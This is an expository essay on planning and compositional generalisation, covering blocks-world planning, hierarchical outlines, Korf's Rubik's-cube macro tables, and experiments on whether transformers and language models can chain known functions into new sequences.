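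Tate suggested that a program could search through every interleaving of the goals and the subgoals they require. That is quick for three moves, but two ten-step plans can be interleaved in 184,756 ways.

### Building from the table up

A planner can avoid this search by putting every block on the table and then building each tower from the bottom. Once all the blocks are on the table, the next block of a tower is always free to move, and the block it goes on is always clear. This order guarantees that every move's preconditions hold, so the planner never has to check how one move will affect a later one. Gupta and Nau show that such a plan needs at most two moves per block. For the Sussman anomaly, the method gives the three-move plan immediately, since C is the only block not already on the table. Some language models use the same strategy.

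Gupta and Nau's *Complexity Results for Blocks-World Planning* (1991) explains what goes wrong when a planner considers "A on B" by itself. Before A goes onto B, B has to be in its final position, with the whole stack beneath it correct. The goals for A and B together imply the order of the moves. Korf's *Macro-Operators* (1985) also traces the conflict to the choice of goals rather than to the blocks. If the planner adds the goal that the bottom block should be on the table and then works upwards, achieving one goal never undoes an earlier one.

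This complicates LeCun's claim that a planner has to predict states wherever steps interact. Here the steps interact under one way of dividing up the task but not under another. But somebody had to think of the better division, and in a less transparent problem, finding it may take most of the effort.

The rule can produce plans that are longer than necessary. If the planner leaves correctly placed blocks alone, its plan is at most twice as long as the shortest one, but finding the shortest is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Suppose A sits on C and D sits on E, and the goal is to have A on E and D on C. Each upper block is sitting on the other's destination, so one has to go to the table first. Gupta and Nau call this a deadlock. In a large problem, moving one block to the table may break several deadlocks at once, and the hard part is finding the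 smallest set of blocks that breaks them all. The Sussman anomaly contains no deadlock, so a program that puts a block in its final position whenever it can will solve it in the fewest moves, even though researchers used it for years to show why planning is difficult.

The rule also requires a table with room for every block, which is easy to overlook because the standard blocks world always provides it. Gupta and Nau considered small tables too. A planner then needs a different method, though finding some plan is still easy. If the blocks also differ in size and none may rest on a smaller one, then for some problems even the shortest plan has exponentially many moves, although each move is as familiar as before.

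### How much an outline saves

Putting everything on the table gives the planner an intermediate goal, and good intermediate goals can save an enormous amount of search. Bergmann and Wilke, in *Building and Refining Abstract Planning Cases by Change of Representation Language*, set out the arithmetic, following earlier work by Korf. If a planner has b choices at each step and needs n steps, it may have to try bⁿ sequences. If an outline divides the plan into parts of n₁, n₂, …, nₖ steps, each with its own goal, the planner can search for the parts separately and try only

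bⁿ¹ + bⁿ² + … + bⁿᵏ

sequences. With ten choices per step, a 20-step plan has 10²⁰ sequences. Five independent parts of four steps each need about 5 × 10⁴ trials. At a million trials a second, that is the difference between three million years and a twentieth of a second.

The 20 steps still take 66 bits to specify, but with the outline the planner can find about 13 bits at a time and check each group of steps against an intermediate goal. Feedback after every step did the same for the toy plan described earlier, but here the planner gets feedback from the lists of effects without having to act first. A 40-step plan in ten such parts takes 10⁵ trials, twice as many as the 20-step plan. *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving* proves that, under suitable assumptions, outlines can reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the plan.

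The parts have to be of similar size. An outline with one 16-step part and four one-step parts still requires about 10¹⁶ trials. The parts also have to be independent. If two of the five interact, the planner must search for their eight steps together, which takes 10⁸ trials, or 2,000 times the total when all five are independent.

Planning programs usually get an outline by ignoring some of the facts, solving the simpler problem that remains, and then restoring those facts. Bergmann and Wilke give an example where this cannot work. A planner has to raise a counter from 0 to 8 in steps of one, while many other actions are also available. The counter's value is a single fact, so the program can either ignore it, which leaves no problem to solve, or keep it, which simplifies nothing. A new vocabulary helps, one that calls 0 to 3 "low", 4 to 7 "medium" and 8 to 11 "high". Going from low to medium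 and then to high divides the eight steps into two groups of four, and with ten choices per step the number of trials falls from 10⁸ to 20,000. In this case, somebody has to supply the terms for the useful level of detail, because the detailed description does not contain them.

### When a planner can fill in any outline

An outline saves no work if the planner cannot fill in its details. *The Downward Refinement Property* (Bacchus and Yang, 1991) defines the condition that rules this out. A way of making outlines has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a detailed solution, a planner can turn *every* outline-level solution into a detailed one without changing the outline.

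In Helmert's delivery problem, for example, a planner first decides which car or truck will carry each parcel and where one vehicle will hand it over to another, and then works out the driving. Cars can always reach any place in their own city, and nothing else in the problem restricts them, so the planner can always find routes that fit a sensible schedule of loading and unloading.

Adding detail can destroy this property. In *Macro-FF*, Botea, Enzenberger and colleagues (2005) mention a finer description in which a truck also needs fuel and a driver. If fuel is limited, the first delivery may use so much that the truck cannot make the second. A schedule that ignored fuel can then fail, even though a different one would have worked.

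Bergmann and Wilke instead require that the planner can solve each part of the outline without interaction with the others. Suppose the truck has exactly enough fuel for both deliveries by the shortest roads. The schedule is feasible, so the planner does not have to change it. But if the planner fills in the first delivery with a detour, the truck will have too little fuel for the second, and the planner must go back and redo the first. The planner can fill in the parts one by one without revisiting earlier ones only if the parts are independently refinable.

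The most exact version of these conditions comes from the situation calculus, a logical language for describing how actions change the world. In *Abstracting Situation Calculus Action Theories*, Banihashemi, De Giacomo and Lespérance (2024) start with a coarse and a fine description of the same agent. A mapping translates each coarse action into a small program of fine actions and each coarse fact into a condition on the fine facts. The coarse description is a sound abstraction if, whenever it implies that a sequence of actions is possible and reaches a goal, the fine description implies that the sequence can be carried out in a way that reaches the translated goal. The formal definition also requires the two descriptions to keep matching after each coarse action. A planner can therefore fill in the details of the first large step before working out those of the second.

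In one example, a shipment has to go from a warehouse to a café. The coarse action "deliver" stands for unloading the shipment and getting a signature. "Take route B" stands for two stretches of road that meet at a place drivers cannot go to in bad weather or with an express shipment. The coarse description replaces these two conditions with a single fact, "priority", which is true if either holds, and adds a rule that priority shipments may not take route B. Without that rule, the description would allow plans that no driver could carry out.

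Ordered monotonicity is a weaker property of outlines. In Helmert's informal version, a planner can derive any detailed solution from some outline by adding steps, while the outline's own actions stay in place and remain relevant. Every plan that works therefore has a suitable outline, but an outline need not lead to a plan that works. For example, "Gain allies, then take power" is an outline of successful coups, but it doesn't guarantee success, because it fits failed coups too.

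The weaker property is also much easier to obtain. Craig Knoblock showed that a program can ensure it by examining which facts depend on which others. Bacchus and Yang found conditions that guarantee downward refinement and are also quick to check, but many problems do not meet them. Bacchus and Yang concede that downward refinement is uncommon in practice, and Helmert writes that planners can rarely guarantee it in actual planning domains.

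### When only some outlines work

For this reason, Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, also studied what happens without the guarantee. In their model, a planner can fill in a given outline at the next level of detail with probability p. Each outline has B possible refinements, which are more detailed outlines with B refinements of their own, down to complete plans. The planner moves down this tree and goes back up whenever it reaches a dead end.

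If p is 1, there are no dead ends. As p falls from there, the search becomes harder and then easier again. An outline that the planner can fill in has, on average, pB refinements that it can fill in further. When p is below 1/B, this average is less than one, so most false leads end after a level or two and waste little work. When p is between 1/B and 1, false leads multiply with each level of detail, and the planner may work one out almost completely before it discovers the flaw. With ten refinements per outline, the average is only a half at p = 0.05 but five at p = 0.5, where each further level multiplies the wasted work by about five.

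The easy region at the low end rarely helps in practice. Most outlines can be refined in so many ways that 1/B is close to zero, and even poor outlines fall in the hard region. In Bacchus and Yang's experiments with two planning programs, outlines saved work only when the program could fill in most of them. Otherwise, they sometimes made planning slower than using no outline.

They also found that it usually helps to deal with the most doubtful matters at the coarsest level, because a hopeless outline then fails before anyone has spent much effort on it. But an outline for something unprecedented may well look plausible enough to work out, and its problems then appear only in the details. The model also makes the questionable assumption that each refinement succeeds or fails independently. In real plans, many versions often fail for the same reason. For example, every attack along the causeways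 of Tenochtitlan was exposed to canoes. A planner that doesn't recognise the common reason will keep trying similar versions instead of rejecting them all together.

### Stored sequences for Rubik's cube

Rubik's cube has 20 pieces that can change places, eight at the corners and twelve along the edges. A player can turn any of the six faces a quarter turn either way or a half turn, which makes 18 possible moves, all legal in every position. These moves can produce about 4.3 × 10¹⁹ positions. Korf calculated that a computer trying a million turns a second would need 700,000 years on average to solve one scrambled cube by brute force.

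When a Rubik's cube is solved one piece at a time, turning it to place the next piece usually displaces the earlier ones. Every published method that Korf knew of broke up finished parts of the cube along the way. With blocks, adding one goal removed the conflict, but nobody had found a comparable set of simple goals for the cube.

Korf also tested whether the appearance of the cube could show which single turn to make. He used the smaller 2 × 2 × 2 cube, whose 3,674,160 positions a computer can search completely. The average position is 8.76 turns from the solution. Korf scored the positions in four ways, for example by counting the pieces in the right place, and compared the scores with the true distances. No score picked out a group of positions that was even one turn closer than average, and the positions that looked most nearly solved were further away than average. These scores therefore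 don't help a player who knows all 18 turns choose between them.

Korf's solution was to use larger steps. A macro-operator, or macro, is a fixed sequence of moves that a planner treats as one action. Each of Korf's macros may disturb pieces already in place, but by the end it has put them all back and placed one more. In *A Program That Learns to Solve Rubik's Cube* (1982), he described a program that solves the cube with such macros and does no search while solving. It uses a table with one column for each piece, in a fixed order, and one row for each place and orientation the piece might have. The program finds the first piece, looks in the first column for the macro that matches the piece's place and orientation, and carries it out. It then does the same for each remaining piece in order until the cube is solved.

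The table is small because the program handles the pieces one at a time. A corner piece can be in eight places and three orientations, so the first corner has 24 possible conditions. The columns for later pieces are shorter because the finished pieces already occupy some of the places. Multiplying the column sizes gives the number of positions of the whole cube, about 4.3 × 10¹⁹, while adding them gives the number of entries in the table, 258. Twenty of these entries are for pieces that are already right and need no moves. The other 238 are macros, none longer than 14 turns, and they are enough to solve every position.

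The solutions take 86.38 turns on average and 134 at worst. Later computer searches have shown that 20 turns are always enough, but the ten human solvers in Korf's informal survey averaged 125.

The method works because a turn's effect on a piece of the cube depends only on where that piece is and how it is oriented. A macro that works once will therefore work on every cube in which the relevant pieces are in the same places, whereas an insulin dose that works for one patient may not work for another.

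Korf proved that a somewhat weaker condition is enough. The effect of a move on a piece may also depend on pieces that come earlier in the order, because the program already knows where those are. The Eight Puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3 × 3 frame, meets this condition if the program records where each tile is and deals with the empty square first, so the table exists. If the program instead records which tile is in each square, no order of the squares meets the condition. Both descriptions contain the same information and the same moves, so the size of the steps does not explain the difference.

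The program doesn't have to look ahead, but it does have to check where the next piece is before choosing each macro, because a macro preserves the pieces already in place and moves the others around. Someone writing down the whole solution in advance would have to work out what each macro does to the unfinished pieces. That is simulation again, although it is much easier than a search because there is only one sequence to follow.

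### Where the table came from

A second program found Korf's macros by searching outwards from the solved cube. After each sequence of turns, it checked the pieces in the chosen order to see which were still in place. If the first four were in place and the fifth had moved, the reverse of that sequence would bring the fifth piece back and leave the first four in place, so the reversed sequence belonged in the fifth column.

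For longer macros, the program looked for two sequences that send the early pieces to the same places. Carrying out one sequence and then the reverse of the other returns those pieces to where they started. The program could therefore find a macro of twelve turns by searching only six turns deep. This cut the number of sequences from about 10¹⁵ (18¹²) to about 34 million (18⁶), before any further reductions. The program filled the last seven gaps in the table by combining macros it had already found.

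The whole search took less than 15 minutes on a computer of the early 1980s. Korf showed that building such a table, which solves every position, takes roughly as long as an ordinary search for the solution to a single position, if that search uses the same intermediate goals. Programmers can also store the results of search in a neural network. Somebody who learns the 238 macros from a book has a precedent for every large step and needs no insight into the cube. Before the table existed, the same person would have known only the single turns and would have had to do the search or invent a method. Korf's program also started with some knowledge, because Korf had supplied the idea of protecting finished pieces and the rule for choosing their order.

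It can also be hard to tell whether such a table is possible. *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* proves that deciding whether a problem has the structure Korf's method needs is PSPACE-complete. General planning in this style is in the same class of very hard problems, so checking whether the method applies can be as hard as planning without it.

In less orderly domains, programs use macros without any such guarantee. Botea and colleagues' system proposes candidate macros, ranks them, tests them on training problems and keeps only the most useful, because every macro adds an option at each step of the search. With ten actions, a search four steps deep covers 10,000 sequences. Adding ten macros raises that to 160,000, unless the macros shorten the plan. The system greatly reduced search in complex domains where it could infer useful structure, but did not eliminate it. With a macro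 for fuelling a truck, assigning a driver and setting off, the planner does not have to rediscover that sequence, but it still has to search for where the truck should go.

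## Small transformers trained on known functions and tested on new sequences

Korf could prove that a macro would work on every cube, but researchers usually cannot prove anything like that about a neural network. Outsiders also do not know what text a commercial language model was trained on, so it is hard for them to tell whether a combination is new to the model. Some researchers therefore train small transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models, on artificial tasks in which they control every training example.

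Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, had small transformers apply a list of functions, in order, to a string of letters and output the resulting string. One benchmark uses six ordinary string operations. Sort puts the letters in alphabetical order, shift replaces each letter with the next one in the alphabet (z becomes a), filter keeps only the vowels, and mode keeps only the most frequent letter, or the alphabetically first if there is a tie. Concatenate and union both append a second string, but union drops repeated letters. The other benchmark uses six random one-to-one mappings, each a table that replaces every letter with a different one.

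Each sequence has two to six functions and uses none of them twice, so there are 30 sequences of two and 720 of six. The basic test trains on four fifths of the sequences of a given length, each with many different strings, and holds out the rest. At length six, a held-out sequence contains the same functions as the training sequences, but in a different order.

Direct models train only on the final string. Step-by-step models also train on the string after each function, and they write out these intermediate strings during testing. If the sequence is a plan, each function is a step and the current string is the state. The experimenters supply both the steps and their order, so the models only have to predict where the plan leads. Doubters think a text predictor cannot do this when the plan is unprecedented.

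On the random mappings, the direct models got every held-out sequence wrong at every length from two to six. They had learned their training data perfectly and were right 90 to 100 per cent of the time when they applied the training sequences to new strings. The step-by-step models were nearly perfect on the held-out sequences.

The direct models may not have learned the individual functions. At length two, a direct model can fit its training data by memorising one combined table for each of the 24 sequences, and none of its training examples applies a single function on its own. But an earlier experiment suggests that this doesn't fully explain why direct models fail on new sequences. Ramesh, Lubana and colleagues (2023), in *Compositional Capabilities of Autoregressive Transformers*, used sequences of five mappings with five options at each position, one of which was to do nothing, giving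 5⁵ = 3,125 possible sequences. Direct models failed on new sequences even after training on 2,000 of them, about 13 of which would have applied just one function. Step-by-step models trained on 30 to 100 sequences handled almost all 3,125.

Ramesh and colleagues trace the difference to the fixed order in which a transformer's layers process data. If an early layer holds the table for F and a later one holds the table for G, a single pass can apply F and then G, but it cannot apply G and then F unless the network has learned second copies. A step-by-step model writes down the result of the first function and then starts again at the first layer. Even so, step-by-step models trained only on single functions could not chain them. They needed some examples of chaining, though reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers, might also teach the skill.

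### Different sequences with the same result

Direct models did much better on the string operations, reaching 70 to 100 per cent accuracy on some held-out sets. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to composition equivalence, in which two different sequences of operations compute the same overall function. For example, each letter in "garden" appears once. Sorting the string gives "adegnr", and applying mode then gives "a". Applying mode first also gives "a", which sorting leaves unchanged. A model trained on one order can therefore answer correctly for the other without combining the operations.

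Some sequences of functions give the same output only for some inputs. Applying mode to "garden" gives "a", which shift turns into "b". Applying shift first gives "hbsefo", and mode then gives "b" as well. But with "zephyr", mode then shift gives "f", while shift then mode gives "a", because shift turns the z into an a. The experiment used strings of six different letters, and the two orders agree on the 77 per cent of these that contain no z.

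A function that does nothing also creates equivalent sequences. Researchers often pad shorter sequences with one so that all sequences have the same length. "Nothing, F, G" and "F, nothing, G" count as different sequences, although they do the same thing. With this padding, the direct models that had scored zero on the random mappings became nearly perfect at the same length.

To measure the effect, Pruthi and colleagues ran all 720 six-function sequences of string operations on 1,000 strings. They linked any two sequences whose outputs agreed on at least a chosen share of the strings, and put all sequences connected by a chain of links into one class. At a threshold of 1 per cent, the 720 sequences fell into 14 classes. The researchers then compared a train-test split in which no test sequence shared a class with a training sequence to one in which every test sequence did.

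| Agreement needed to link two sequences | Direct accuracy, no classes shared | Direct accuracy, all classes shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 | 0.70 |
| 25% | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 50% | 0.28 | 0.84 |
| 75% | 0.68 | 0.88 |
| 95% | 0.84 | 0.91 |

The 1 per cent threshold is the strictest because it keeps even weakly related sequences apart. At 95 per cent, shift-then-mode and mode-then-shift count as unrelated, so one can be in training while the other is in the test. An experimenter who chose the 95 per cent threshold would conclude that direct models handle new functions well.

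The classes also differ in how their sequences end. One large class mostly ends with union or concatenate followed by shift, and another ends with union followed by concatenate. Holding out a whole class may therefore also hold out particular endings, which could explain some of the drop to 0.04. The random mappings with one do-nothing function give a cleaner comparison, because their 5,040 possible orders fall into groups of seven orders that differ only in where the do-nothing function comes. Accuracy again rose with the share of groups that appeared in training, and the models needed training on four or five members of a group before they could handle the rest.

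In another experiment by Ramesh and colleagues, each sequence combined one of 25 mappings of letters with one of 25 rearrangements of their positions. All 625 combinations compute different functions, but direct models trained on 250 of them could do the others. So Pruthi and colleagues seem to go too far when they conclude that direct models fail on any sequence that produces a new overall function. Direct models may be able to combine functions that do not interact, as in this experiment, where a mapping changes which letters appear and a rearrangement changes where they stand.

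In the last test, Llama 3 8B, an open language model with eight billion parameters, had to predict the output of real code. Pruthi and colleagues chose nine programming problems, each with six solutions written in different ways, and gave the model extra training that included four of the six solutions to some of the problems. Its accuracy rose substantially on the remaining solutions to those problems, but barely improved on problems with no solutions in the extra training. Replacing the functions' names with random strings made no difference, so the model was not simply recognising the names. Accuracy did improve on a few problems with no solutions in the extra training, and different solutions to a problem may share stretches of code as well as results, so the solutions' equivalence is probably not the only cause.

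### New parts or new results

These findings make it harder to say when a plan is new. Comparing its steps with those of earlier plans can give a different answer from comparing what the plans do. Moving a step that does nothing creates a new list of steps with the same result, and a plotter who sends a forged email instead of a forged letter has changed the plan about as little. But reordering six familiar functions can produce an overall function that no training sequence computed. The direct models' success depended mostly on whether the overall function was familiar, and Pruthi and colleagues argue that tests should define "unseen" by that function.

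But comparing results also requires choosing a level of detail. Whether two sequences "do the same thing" depends on how often their results must agree, and in the table that choice alone moves the accuracy on supposedly new functions from 0.04 to 0.84. A computer can quickly work out what 720 sequences do to 1,000 strings, and the answers are certain. But to find out whether a new plan for a coup has the same effects as an old one, somebody would have to predict its effects, and the comparison was meant to settle whether a model can do that.

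### Familiar positions and neighbours

Step-by-step models have their own weakness, which Pruthi and colleagues describe in terms of module coverage. Each function is a module, and coverage is good if modules appear in the same positions and next to the same neighbours in training as in the test. If filter appears in many training sequences but never comes first, a test sequence that starts with filter has poor coverage by position. If sort and filter both appear often but filter never directly follows sort, "sort, filter" has poor coverage by neighbour. Coverage comes close to measuring whether a step is familiar in context, rather than just familiar somewhere, but it ignores the state.

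For each position, the researchers measured the gap between test and training as

D = Σ P_test(f) × ln(P_test(f) / P_train(f)),

where the sum runs over the functions f, and then averaged over positions. The gap is zero if the frequencies match. If filter comes first in half the test sequences but in only 1 per cent of the training sequences, it adds 0.5 × ln 50, or about 2. At the most extreme setting, the sampling weights at each position favoured three functions over the other three by 220 to 1 in training, and the reverse in the test.

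Accuracy fell steadily as the gap grew, for both direct and step-by-step models and on both benchmarks. The skewed sampling also cut the number of different training sequences from 360 to 50, which could have caused the fall by itself. The researchers checked this by comparing against models trained on equally few sequences without the skew. The effect of position was then smaller but still significant on the string operations, and it explained nearly all of the fall on the random mappings. Missing neighbours mattered less, and accuracy on the random mappings held up until some pairs were almost or entirely absent from training.

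Changing the number of functions also disturbs coverage, because the padding moves the other functions into different positions. Step-by-step models that were nearly perfect at their training length did well at similar lengths and worse at lengths further from it.

Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, found a much worse failure with only two functions. One replaced each letter with the letter 13 places on in the alphabet, and the other moved the first letter of the string to the end. The models trained on three of the four possible two-step sequences, writing out the intermediate string after the first step. On the fourth, which applied the second function twice, they got the intermediate string right every time but the whole answer right only 0.01 per cent of the time.

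Coverage may explain why these models failed where those of Pruthi and colleagues succeeded. In the three training sequences, whenever the first step moved a letter, the second step replaced the letters. In those cases, the model could fit its data perfectly without using the name of the second function. With six functions and 24 training pairs, each function is followed by four others on average, so the model has to use the second function's name. In the experiment of Zhao and colleagues, the models generally learned the missing kind of sequence quickly when it made up 0.015 per cent of further training data.

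Training sequences can cover every option at every position with few examples. *Task Generalization With AutoRegressive Compositional Structure* (2025) proves that if a task consists of T steps with D options each, a suitable learner can generalise to all Dᵀ tasks after training on about D ln(100DT) random ones. For the five positions and five options that Ramesh and colleagues used, this comes to 40 of the 3,125 sequences, in line with the 30 to 100 that their step-by-step models needed. The formula can be understood as a count of the random sequences needed for this coverage. After n random sequences, the chance that a particular option has not appeared at a particular position is at most e^(−n/D). With n = 40 that is about 1 in 3,000, and there are only 25 combinations of option and position, so the chance that any is missing is below 1 per cent.

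### How far swapping familiar parts can reach

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact account of what people mean when they say a model is "just pattern matching". The functions stay fixed and the inputs vary. Suppose a model sees three symbols and must predict a fourth. In training, "3, 8" and "5, 1" give the same answer whenever the same third symbol follows them. If the model has also seen the answer to "3, 8, 9", it can give that answer for "5, 1, 9", which it has never seen.

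Two fragments are functionally k-equivalent if they appear in at least k shared contexts in the training data and produce the same result in every one. An input is within k-coverage if one can reach it from a training example by swapping equivalent fragments any number of times. Chang and colleagues define pattern matching as generalisation by such swaps, so it cannot extend beyond k-coverage. Anyone with the training data can compute this boundary before testing the model.

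In the main experiment, which used 50 symbols, one random table combined the first two symbols into a hidden middle value, and a second combined that value with the third symbol. With 10,000 training examples, models inevitably stayed at chance on inputs outside coverage, however long they trained, because each of those inputs required a random table entry that had never come up in training. More informatively, models learned a covered input faster and more reliably when more shared contexts supported the necessary swap. Under the weakest standard for coverage, which requires only one shared context, 5,000 examples covered every test input whose table entries had appeared in training. But the models did not get all of those inputs right until they had about 20,000 examples, a third of the roughly 61,000 possible ones.

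The number of examples needed also grows quickly with the number of symbols. Chang and colleagues prove that a learner of this kind needs roughly n^(2.5 − 0.5/k) examples for n symbols, and they measured an exponent of 2.26. With that exponent, four times as many symbols would require about 23 times as many examples. The exponent hardly changed between models with 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters. With three tables in a row, writing out the middle values reduced the exponent from 2.58 to 1.76.

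It helped less when the second symbol went into both tables. The models had trouble even with nearly all possible combinations in training, and writing out the middle value did not completely solve the problem. The last table now needs the second symbol as well as the middle value, so two pairs with the same middle value are interchangeable only if their second symbols also match. There are up to 2,500 states to distinguish instead of 50, so each has fewer precedents. Chang and colleagues describe the problem as a failure to form a single representation of the middle value, but that value is no longer the whole state. Plans often have this structure. For example, a truck's route determines both when the first parcel arrives and how much fuel is left for the second.

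Chang and colleagues name two ways a network can generalise beyond pattern matching in this sense. It can use a general property of a function, such as the order of its inputs not mattering, or it can reuse the same function in a new position. Step-by-step models seem to reuse functions this way when they apply a table they learned at one position to a string they have just written at another.

### Whether the written strings are a simulation

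A step-by-step model works out the state after each function before moving on to the next, so it appears to simulate the sequence. Each prediction is also as familiar as it could be, because the model only has to apply one known table to the current string. For these models, simulating a new sequence and relying on precedent are the same activity, since every step has a precedent.

That description is only right if the model uses the strings it writes. It apparently does on the random mappings, because the final answer is right exactly as often as the whole series of strings. On the ordinary string operations, Pruthi and colleagues found correct answers after incorrect intermediate strings, and they think equivalences had taught the models shortcuts. Zhao and colleagues saw an extreme case when they trained models on one order of their two functions and tested them on the other. The final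 string was always right even though the intermediate string was always wrong. Replacing letters and then moving one gives the same result as doing these in the reverse order, so the models could apply the functions in the order they were trained on and still get the correct answer.

Erasing the written states is a more direct test. In *Ceiling of a Task*, He, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on a problem equivalent to turning an object repeatedly and naming its final orientation, one of 60. Models that wrote down the orientation after every turn were always right, for up to 128 turns. When the researchers replaced the written orientations with filler just before the model answered, accuracy fell to chance, 1 in 60. Models trained to skip some orientations also stayed at chance, so the models had to write down the orientation after every turn.

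Without notes, a network with two layers could keep track of about 8 turns, one with four layers about 30, and one with eight about 110. So the network does simulate some turns internally, but the number of layers limits how many. He and colleagues prove that such a limit holds for this problem however a transformer is trained. Their account also explains how strings of dots could replace readable reasoning in earlier experiments. Dots let the network do more work in parallel, but they don't carry a result from one pass to the next, so they can't help with a long series of steps that depend on each other.

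Larger models show the same dependence on written working. Qwen3-32B, an open reasoning model, named the orientation after four turns 62 per cent of the time with its written working and at most 3 per cent without it. On two sets of mathematics problems, erasing the working lowered open models' scores by between 52 and 82 percentage points.

Most of these experiments use tiny networks and short sequences without branches. The networks of Pruthi and colleagues had three layers, though twelve-layer versions behaved similarly. By contrast, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, used a model with 59.5 million parameters and designed a small programming language with conditions, procedures and recursion. Every program in this language runs as a series of lookups and replacements of a few fixed kinds. The model trained on single steps from random,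 meaningless programs. It then ran programs that people had written, including binary multiplication and a solver for logic puzzles, without a wrong token. Some runs took 7,552 lines, about 60 times the longest in training.

Xu and colleagues deliberately generated training steps for situations that random programs rarely reach. A separate routine deleted working once it was finished, so the model saw little beyond the current state. With this help, familiarity with the smallest steps was enough for the model to carry out long computations it had never seen. But a person had written each program, including the one that searches for a solution to a logic puzzle, so the model worked out what each instruction would do but never had to decide which instruction should come next.

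## Whether combining known skills must itself be learned

Ramesh and colleagues found that transformers trained only on single functions could not chain them, even when the models wrote out every intermediate string. If large language models are the same, they need precedents for combining the steps of a plan as well as for each step. Several groups have tested this since 2025, mostly with reinforcement learning from checked answers. In this training, a model attempts each problem several times without being shown a solution, a program checks only the final answers, and the training then makes the working that led to right answers more probable.

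### Practice on one function or on two

In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* (2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026, Yuan, Chen and colleagues tried to separate learning individual skills from learning to combine them. They wrote 25 string functions, such as doubling every letter or removing adjacent repeats, and gave them meaningless names like func_16. In the first stage, the open language model Llama 3.1 8B was shown the code for single functions and worked out what they do to short strings. The researchers kept the correct worked solutions, removed the code from the questions and trained the model on the resulting question-and-solution pairs, so it had to memorise what each name stood for. Each of the roughly 116,000 training examples used only one function.

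In the second stage, the model saw only the functions' names. One copy got reinforcement learning on single functions, and another got it on pairs such as func_2(func_16(x)), where func_16 acts first. A third copy practised pairs by imitation. The researchers collected its own correct answers and trained it to predict them word by word. This stage used only some of the functions, and the test problems used the others, which the model had never seen in any combination.

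| Functions in the test problem | Reinforcement learning on single functions | Imitation on pairs | Reinforcement learning on pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | below 25% | about 15% | about 64% |
| 3 | near 0% | below 3% | about 30% |
| 4 | near 0% | below 3% | about 15% |

The first copy was right about 90 per cent of the time on single functions, so it had the individual skills. Its mistakes on three-function problems were mostly of two kinds. More than half of its answers dealt with one function and ignored the others, and over a third misread how the functions nested. The copy trained by imitation on pairs of functions failed in the same ways. After reinforcement learning on pairs, the model never ignored the other functions, and its most common mistake was to get a single function wrong.

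Even this copy got worse quickly as the problems grew longer. It solved 64 per cent of the two-function problems, which would mean 80 per cent accuracy per function if its mistakes were independent. At that rate it should have solved 51 per cent of the three-function problems, but it solved only 30 per cent. One likely reason is that some functions lengthen the string. The first stage used strings of three to ten letters, but two doublings turn ten letters into 40 before the third function acts. The copy has then practised the third function, but not on strings that long.

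The list of 25 also contains three functions twice under different names, so some test pairs may be equivalent to training pairs in the sense Pruthi and colleagues describe. That could slightly inflate the score on pairs, but it hardly explains the success on combinations of three and four functions.

Yuan and colleagues then tested whether the skill carries over to Countdown, a game in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. For example, players can make 99 from 95, 14 and 18 with 95 + 18 − 14. A model that had learned the basics of both tasks solved about 17 per cent of three-number puzzles. Reinforcement learning on single string functions raised this to about 20 per cent, and including pairs of string functions raised it to 35 per cent, without any reinforcement learning on Countdown. A model that had practised combining strings but had not learned the basics of Countdown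 failed completely, so the practice helped only when the model already knew those basics.

A similar effect appears with ordinary mathematics problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) links problems into chains, in which the answer to one supplies a value for the next. After training on chains of two, a model with four billion parameters solved 69 per cent of chains of three, compared with 40 per cent after reinforcement learning on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, the figures were 78 and 58 per cent.

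It is less clear that reinforcement learning created the skill. Llama's earlier training data almost certainly included a lot of ordinary code, in which functions often call other functions. The researchers then trained it on 116,000 examples that each contained one function, which may have taught it to handle one function and stop. Reinforcement learning on pairs may have undone that. On five-function problems, the gap between the copy trained on pairs and the model from the first stage grew from 4 percentage points with one attempt to about 25 with 1,024 attempts. This is good evidence that the training made new problems solvable in practice, but it doesn't settle whether the ability to combine functions came from the pairs or from the code in Llama's earlier training data.

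### An experiment in which the same training failed

In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) got the opposite result with Qwen2.5 1.5B, a smaller open model. Their task was arithmetic with only 11 numbers, which wrap round like the hours on a clock and are written as arbitrary symbols. In some problems the model must find the result of a series of operations, and in others it is given the result and must find the starting number. A composition problem chains several of these together. For example, the model might first have to find the number that gives 5 when multiplied by 5, which is 1, and then the number that gives 1 when added to that answer.

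Two copies of the model were first trained to imitate 2,048 worked solutions. One copy's examples included chains of two parts, while the other's included only separate problems. Both were then trained by reinforcement learning on chains of three to five parts. The copy trained on two-part chains improved substantially, but the other did not improve at all, although it had been trained on both kinds of problem. Krishnamurthy and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning can extend the ability to combine skills but does not teach it from scratch, and they note that this is in tension with Yuan and colleagues' result.

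The most important difference between the designs is probably the length of the problems at the start of reinforcement learning. Yuan's model started with pairs, the shortest possible combination, whereas Krishnamurthy's started with at least three parts, some of them two steps long. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen reasoning that sometimes succeeds. Yuan's model already solved about 5 per cent of three-function problems before the second stage, and presumably more of the pairs. At 5 per cent, a batch of 16 attempts has a 56 per cent chance of containing at least one right answer to reinforce.

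Krishnamurthy's task also made lucky answers common. It has 11 possible answers, so a model that mishandles the chain and guesses will be right about one time in eleven. If it guesses on all eight attempts in a batch, at least one is right about half the time, and training then reinforces reasoning that did not combine any skills. In Yuan's task, a guess is very unlikely to produce the right string.

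Yuan's model was also about five times as large as Krishnamurthy's, was trained on 50,000 problems instead of 1,024, and learned from reasoning it wrote in its own words instead of a fixed template. Together these differences could easily explain the conflicting results, but neither experiment separates their effects. The obvious test would be to train Krishnamurthy's second copy with reinforcement learning on two-part chains and see whether it improves.

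The failure also illustrates the granularity problem. The second copy had practised carrying a number from one step to the next within problems of two to five arithmetic steps, but it had never practised carrying a number from one *problem* to the next. Its practice at combining steps did not help it combine problems.

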